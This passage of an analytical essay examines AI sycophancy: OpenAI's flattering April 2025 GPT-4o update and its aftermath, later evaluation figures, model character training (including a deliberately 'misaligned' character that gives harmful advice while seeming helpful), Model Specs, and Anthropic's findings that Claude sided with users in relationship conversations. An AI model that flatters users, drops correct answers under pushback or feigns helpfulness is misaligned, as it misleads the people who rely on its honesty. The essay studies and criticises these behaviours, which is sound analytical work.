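Former employees welcomed the post-mortem. Ryan Lowe was glad that OpenAI had shared the details, but considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, respected OpenAI's plain admission that it had no test for sycophancy. He hoped it would now build a test for every goal in the Model Spec.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. He thought expert testers should be able to block a launch until they were persuaded to drop their objections. He also complained that OpenAI tests for particular faults rather than for worrying behaviour in general, so adding a sycophancy test would not help it catch the next unexpected problem.

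OpenAI promised part of this. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This gives testers' views more weight but doesn't let testers veto a launch. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, and let some volunteers try certain models early. It had said in its first statement that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

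OpenAI later published sycophancy results for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. Early measurements from real use showed a drop of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, still relies on these figures for its account of ChatGPT's progress, though they come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Some users were still complaining of flattery in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, although the results of the reporter's own five tests did not match those complaints.

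Less evidence is available for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. It has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't use it to compare these models' sycophancy with GPT-5's. It does cover a related problem, emotional reliance, using long simulated conversations with users who try to draw out bad responses. The table shows the share of responses that did not comply with OpenAI's policies, whereas the card gives the share that did.

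| Simulated conversations about | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Mental health | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

OpenAI acknowledged that the new model was significantly worse than the June version on self-harm. It launched the model anyway, saying that tests with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable responses and that it would look into why the results disagreed. This resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good results from users more weight than a warning from inside the company. But this time OpenAI was checking for harmful responses, which is better evidence than whether users liked the model. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and the new model did better on self-harm than the May version. The decision may have been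 reasonable, but outsiders can't judge because OpenAI gives no figures in the card from the tests with real users. OpenAI did report the problem publicly, as it had promised to do for updates.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that OpenAI ran before staff could use its next major model widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them as part of its response to the model's ability to attack computer systems, so they don't show that flattery alone would now stop a launch. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three kinds of simulated conversation.

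Meanwhile, commercial pressure had grown, as Schneider expected. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to the Journal report that Low reposted, Altman wrote in a memo that the priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that OpenAI should top rankings like LMArena. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

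In the memo, Altman also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, Fortune (2025) reported. Lambert had treated advertising as an opportunity that OpenAI's culture led it to forgo. Seven months after his essay, the company had plans for advertising, which would give it a direct financial reason to want users to visit more often. Altman put work on ChatGPT ahead of those plans, but he wanted that work to make more use of the kind of data that had helped cause the sycophancy in April.

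## Can a lab choose its model's character, and can outsiders check?

Even if OpenAI makes better use of user signals, as Altman wanted, someone still has to decide which reactions to trust and what to reward. Lambert calls this craft "the art of the model" and thinks it takes "a qualitative eye, deep intuition, and bold stances". Staff form the model's character through small decisions about which examples to keep, which of two good answers to prefer and how much weight to give each reward.

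Lambert also thinks the best models are the ones "closest to going too far". His example is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that impressed him with new behaviours but also hallucinated in strange new ways. He wonders, though he has no figures, whether the April update was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

### Taste and checkable answers

Lambert expects training on checkable answers, unlike RLHF, to "saturate". He explains in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that nobody can model human preferences precisely, so developers will keep facing the same trade-offs as people use AI for new things.

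OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports this half of the contrast. A more intelligent model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be measured objectively. But people disagree about what makes an answer "helpful and safe", and making a model more intelligent doesn't determine which trade-offs they should want.

The other half is a forecast, and Lambert gives no measurements to support it. The two halves also aren't true opposites, because a method can saturate, meaning it stops producing gains, while the problem it addresses remains unsolved. Preference training could stop improving models long before people agree on what a good model is like, since that is a matter of taste with no final answer. Lambert's own example also makes the distinction less clear, because o3 is a reasoning model and still came close to going too far.

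Tests can also detect some kinds of sycophancy, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They can't settle how gently a model should tell someone that a business plan is weak. Lambert is right that questions of taste have no final answer, but developers can still measure and reduce a known fault.

### Training a character on purpose

Lambert writes that most of the intended improvements in the April update were to the model's personality, so OpenAI was shaping its character deliberately. But he also calls the resulting character an error. Both can be true if developers only partly control what their training produces.

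Lambert later helped test how much control labs have over a model's character. Character training is post-training aimed at a model's traits, values and manner, and companies publish little about how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, including Lambert, released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open models to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones and a "misaligned" one that gives harmful advice while seeming to help.

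For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous character begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease". Training then had two stages:

1. **Distillation.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The model in training answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained that model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
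2. **Introspection.** The model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as biographies and letters to an earlier version of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it to imitate these texts, so that it would learn details of the character that the ten statements left out.

The first stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the earlier formula for trained odds, so that the change in the odds serves as the reward gap:

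reward gap = β × log(trained odds / starting odds)

The odds here compare the teacher's answer with the model's own. Training widens the gap between the two, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into the probability that the teacher's answer is preferred. The researchers set β to 0.1, so multiplying the odds by about 150 gives a gap of 0.5, or a 62% chance that the teacher's answer is preferred.

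To test how robust the characters were, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 had produced a response, then told the models to drop any role-play and checked whether the classifier could still recognise the character. They compared character training with putting the constitution in a system prompt and with activation steering, which pushes the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Models with only a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and character training did best on average.

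In another test, the original model gave the first answer and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score for that test, where 1 means no mistakes, and how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from the other methods.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
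| F1, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The coherence results are less reliable than the F1 scores. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Gemma's 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, is also too close to 50% to show an advantage over prompting.

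Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, concludes that giving a model a character is easy, but making sure the training data matches your intentions is hard. Data meant to produce one personality can easily go "wrong in an unexpected way". The study supports the first point, at least for small models. It didn't measure the second, but the researchers had to revise their constitutions after testing early models.

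One of the study's results also illustrates the difficulty. The "flourishing" character is meant to tell people hard truths, but when the researchers trained Qwen to adopt it, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. The loving character caused a similar drop. Maiya and colleagues regard only the misaligned character's losses as notable, and the flourishing and loving characters changed Llama's and Gemma's scores less. Still, a developer who wanted a more candid model would need to know about a drop like this.

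OpenAI later had a similar problem in its own products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to other modes during training, and OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026.

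OpenAI chose the nerdy character but not the goblins. The April update fits the same pattern, so Lambert can call character a deliberate choice and the flattery an accident without contradicting himself. But this explains only how the model came to flatter people. OpenAI separately decided to release it after its testers had objected.

### What a company can publish about its aims

Outsiders can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether its developer intended it. Lambert therefore wants every leading lab to publish a Model Spec, which he prefers to a published system prompt. He quotes Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, as saying that developers write tests first and then look for a prompt that passes them. This means a system prompt contains whatever wording passed the tests, while a spec gives a rough idea of what the tests were for.

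Lambert gives the example of Google's Gemini, which caused a backlash by forcing diversity into its answers and making them historically inaccurate. He thinks people would have forgiven this more easily if Google had already published a commitment to factual accuracy. Because OpenAI's spec already ruled out sycophancy, anyone could see that the April update contradicted the company's stated aims.

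Lambert had earlier suggested using specs in regulation in the Interconnects post *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*. He quotes Altman's hope that a spec would make clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision". Lambert thinks a lab could reasonably bear more liability if people often cause harm by exploiting behaviour that the lab trained on purpose. He would start by requiring only some disclosure.

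Willison, by contrast, wanted OpenAI to publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, so that people wouldn't have to extract them with tricks. But prompts can mislead. Willison first blamed the line in the leaked April prompt about matching the user's vibe, then added that OpenAI had confirmed it wasn't the cause. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, cites a case where the prompt was at fault, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok that led the chatbot to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. Companies can publish both a spec and their prompts. In Grok's case, a spec could have confirmed that the behaviour was unintended, but only the prompt would have revealed the cause.

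Lambert also distinguishes a spec from a constitution used in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate preference data. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert describes these principles as inputs whose effect on the final model is hard to predict. A spec describes the intended result, so people can compare it directly with what the model does.

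This distinction fits Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 less well. Anthropic still uses the document in training, where Claude uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses. But the company also calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour. Lambert himself says the two approaches are converging.

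The two documents still differ in audience and style. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and explains its reasons in much of it, but sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI wrote its spec mainly for people and illustrates many of its rules with good and bad answers. Under the spec, the assistant should be warm but must not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy. A reader can check a reply against a rule like that more easily than against a general appeal to good judgement, although Anthropic's constitution also has some plain rules, including one against lying.

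Even with a detailed spec, outsiders can't always tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a decision. OpenAI usually writes its spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a mismatch may reflect behaviour it hasn't trained yet. A spec is also only the company's account of what it wants. OpenAI has promised in its spec not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but outsiders can't tell from that promise how much return rates influence its choice of model.

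### Does the model follow the spec?

By 2026 Lambert had added his own caveat that a spec's value depends on how much effort a company puts into getting its model to comply. Outsiders can't see that effort, and a company with an excellent spec may put in much less of it than a company with a mediocre one.

Outsiders can see some of the results, however. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in OpenAI's spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%.

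These figures suggest that OpenAI's models have got better at following its spec, but the evidence is limited. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use. Some of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The set also has fewer than three conversations per point on average, too few to show much about a single fault such as sycophancy.

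Chan proposes that developers report a test for every behaviour in their spec, or explain why they have none. Before April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no release test for it, and this kind of report would have exposed that gap. Chan also wants companies to publish results from real use and describe how they make models follow the spec. But these reports would be hard to verify, and a low score might mean that a behaviour is hard to train, not that the company made little effort. Companies might also make their specs vaguer to get better scores.

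### One default model for very different users

Lambert thinks it is hard to tune one default model for everyone because users want different things, and the later history of GPT-4o shows how much their wishes differ. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so intensely that OpenAI restored the model for paying users within about 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

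OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share among people who could choose it may have been higher, since OpenAI had restored it only to paying users. They protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Lambert quotes one plea: "Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human."

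The protests show that some people were strongly attached to a personality that others found annoying, but not that the personality was good for the people attached to it. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*.

OpenAI responded by letting users pick a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), such customisation should never override anything more important than "guidelines", the level that covers tone and style, so a user should be able to get a warmer model without getting a less truthful one. In practice, it may be hard to change warmth without affecting truthfulness. The goblin habit spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had trained it into, and in tests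 by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, personal profiles made all 14 models more agreeable.

A model's behaviour can also vary with the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic used another classifier to assess whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

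Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. A low overall rate can therefore hide a serious problem in one area, much as Lambert imagined for the April update.

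Anthropic thinks pressure from users is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But at those rates, the extra pushback would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or most of the difference has another cause, such as the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

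To reduce the problem, Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship conversations, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the constitution. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic found these difficult test cases through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas OpenAI had used such ratings as a reward. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new data, because it changed many other things between the two models.

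These results support Lambert's concern about averages more than his focus on the single default model. The same person may ask Claude about a tax form one day and about a partner the next, so giving each user a different model wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's default model also improved without being split into several. The model still has to behave differently in different situations, and its developer has to test each one separately.
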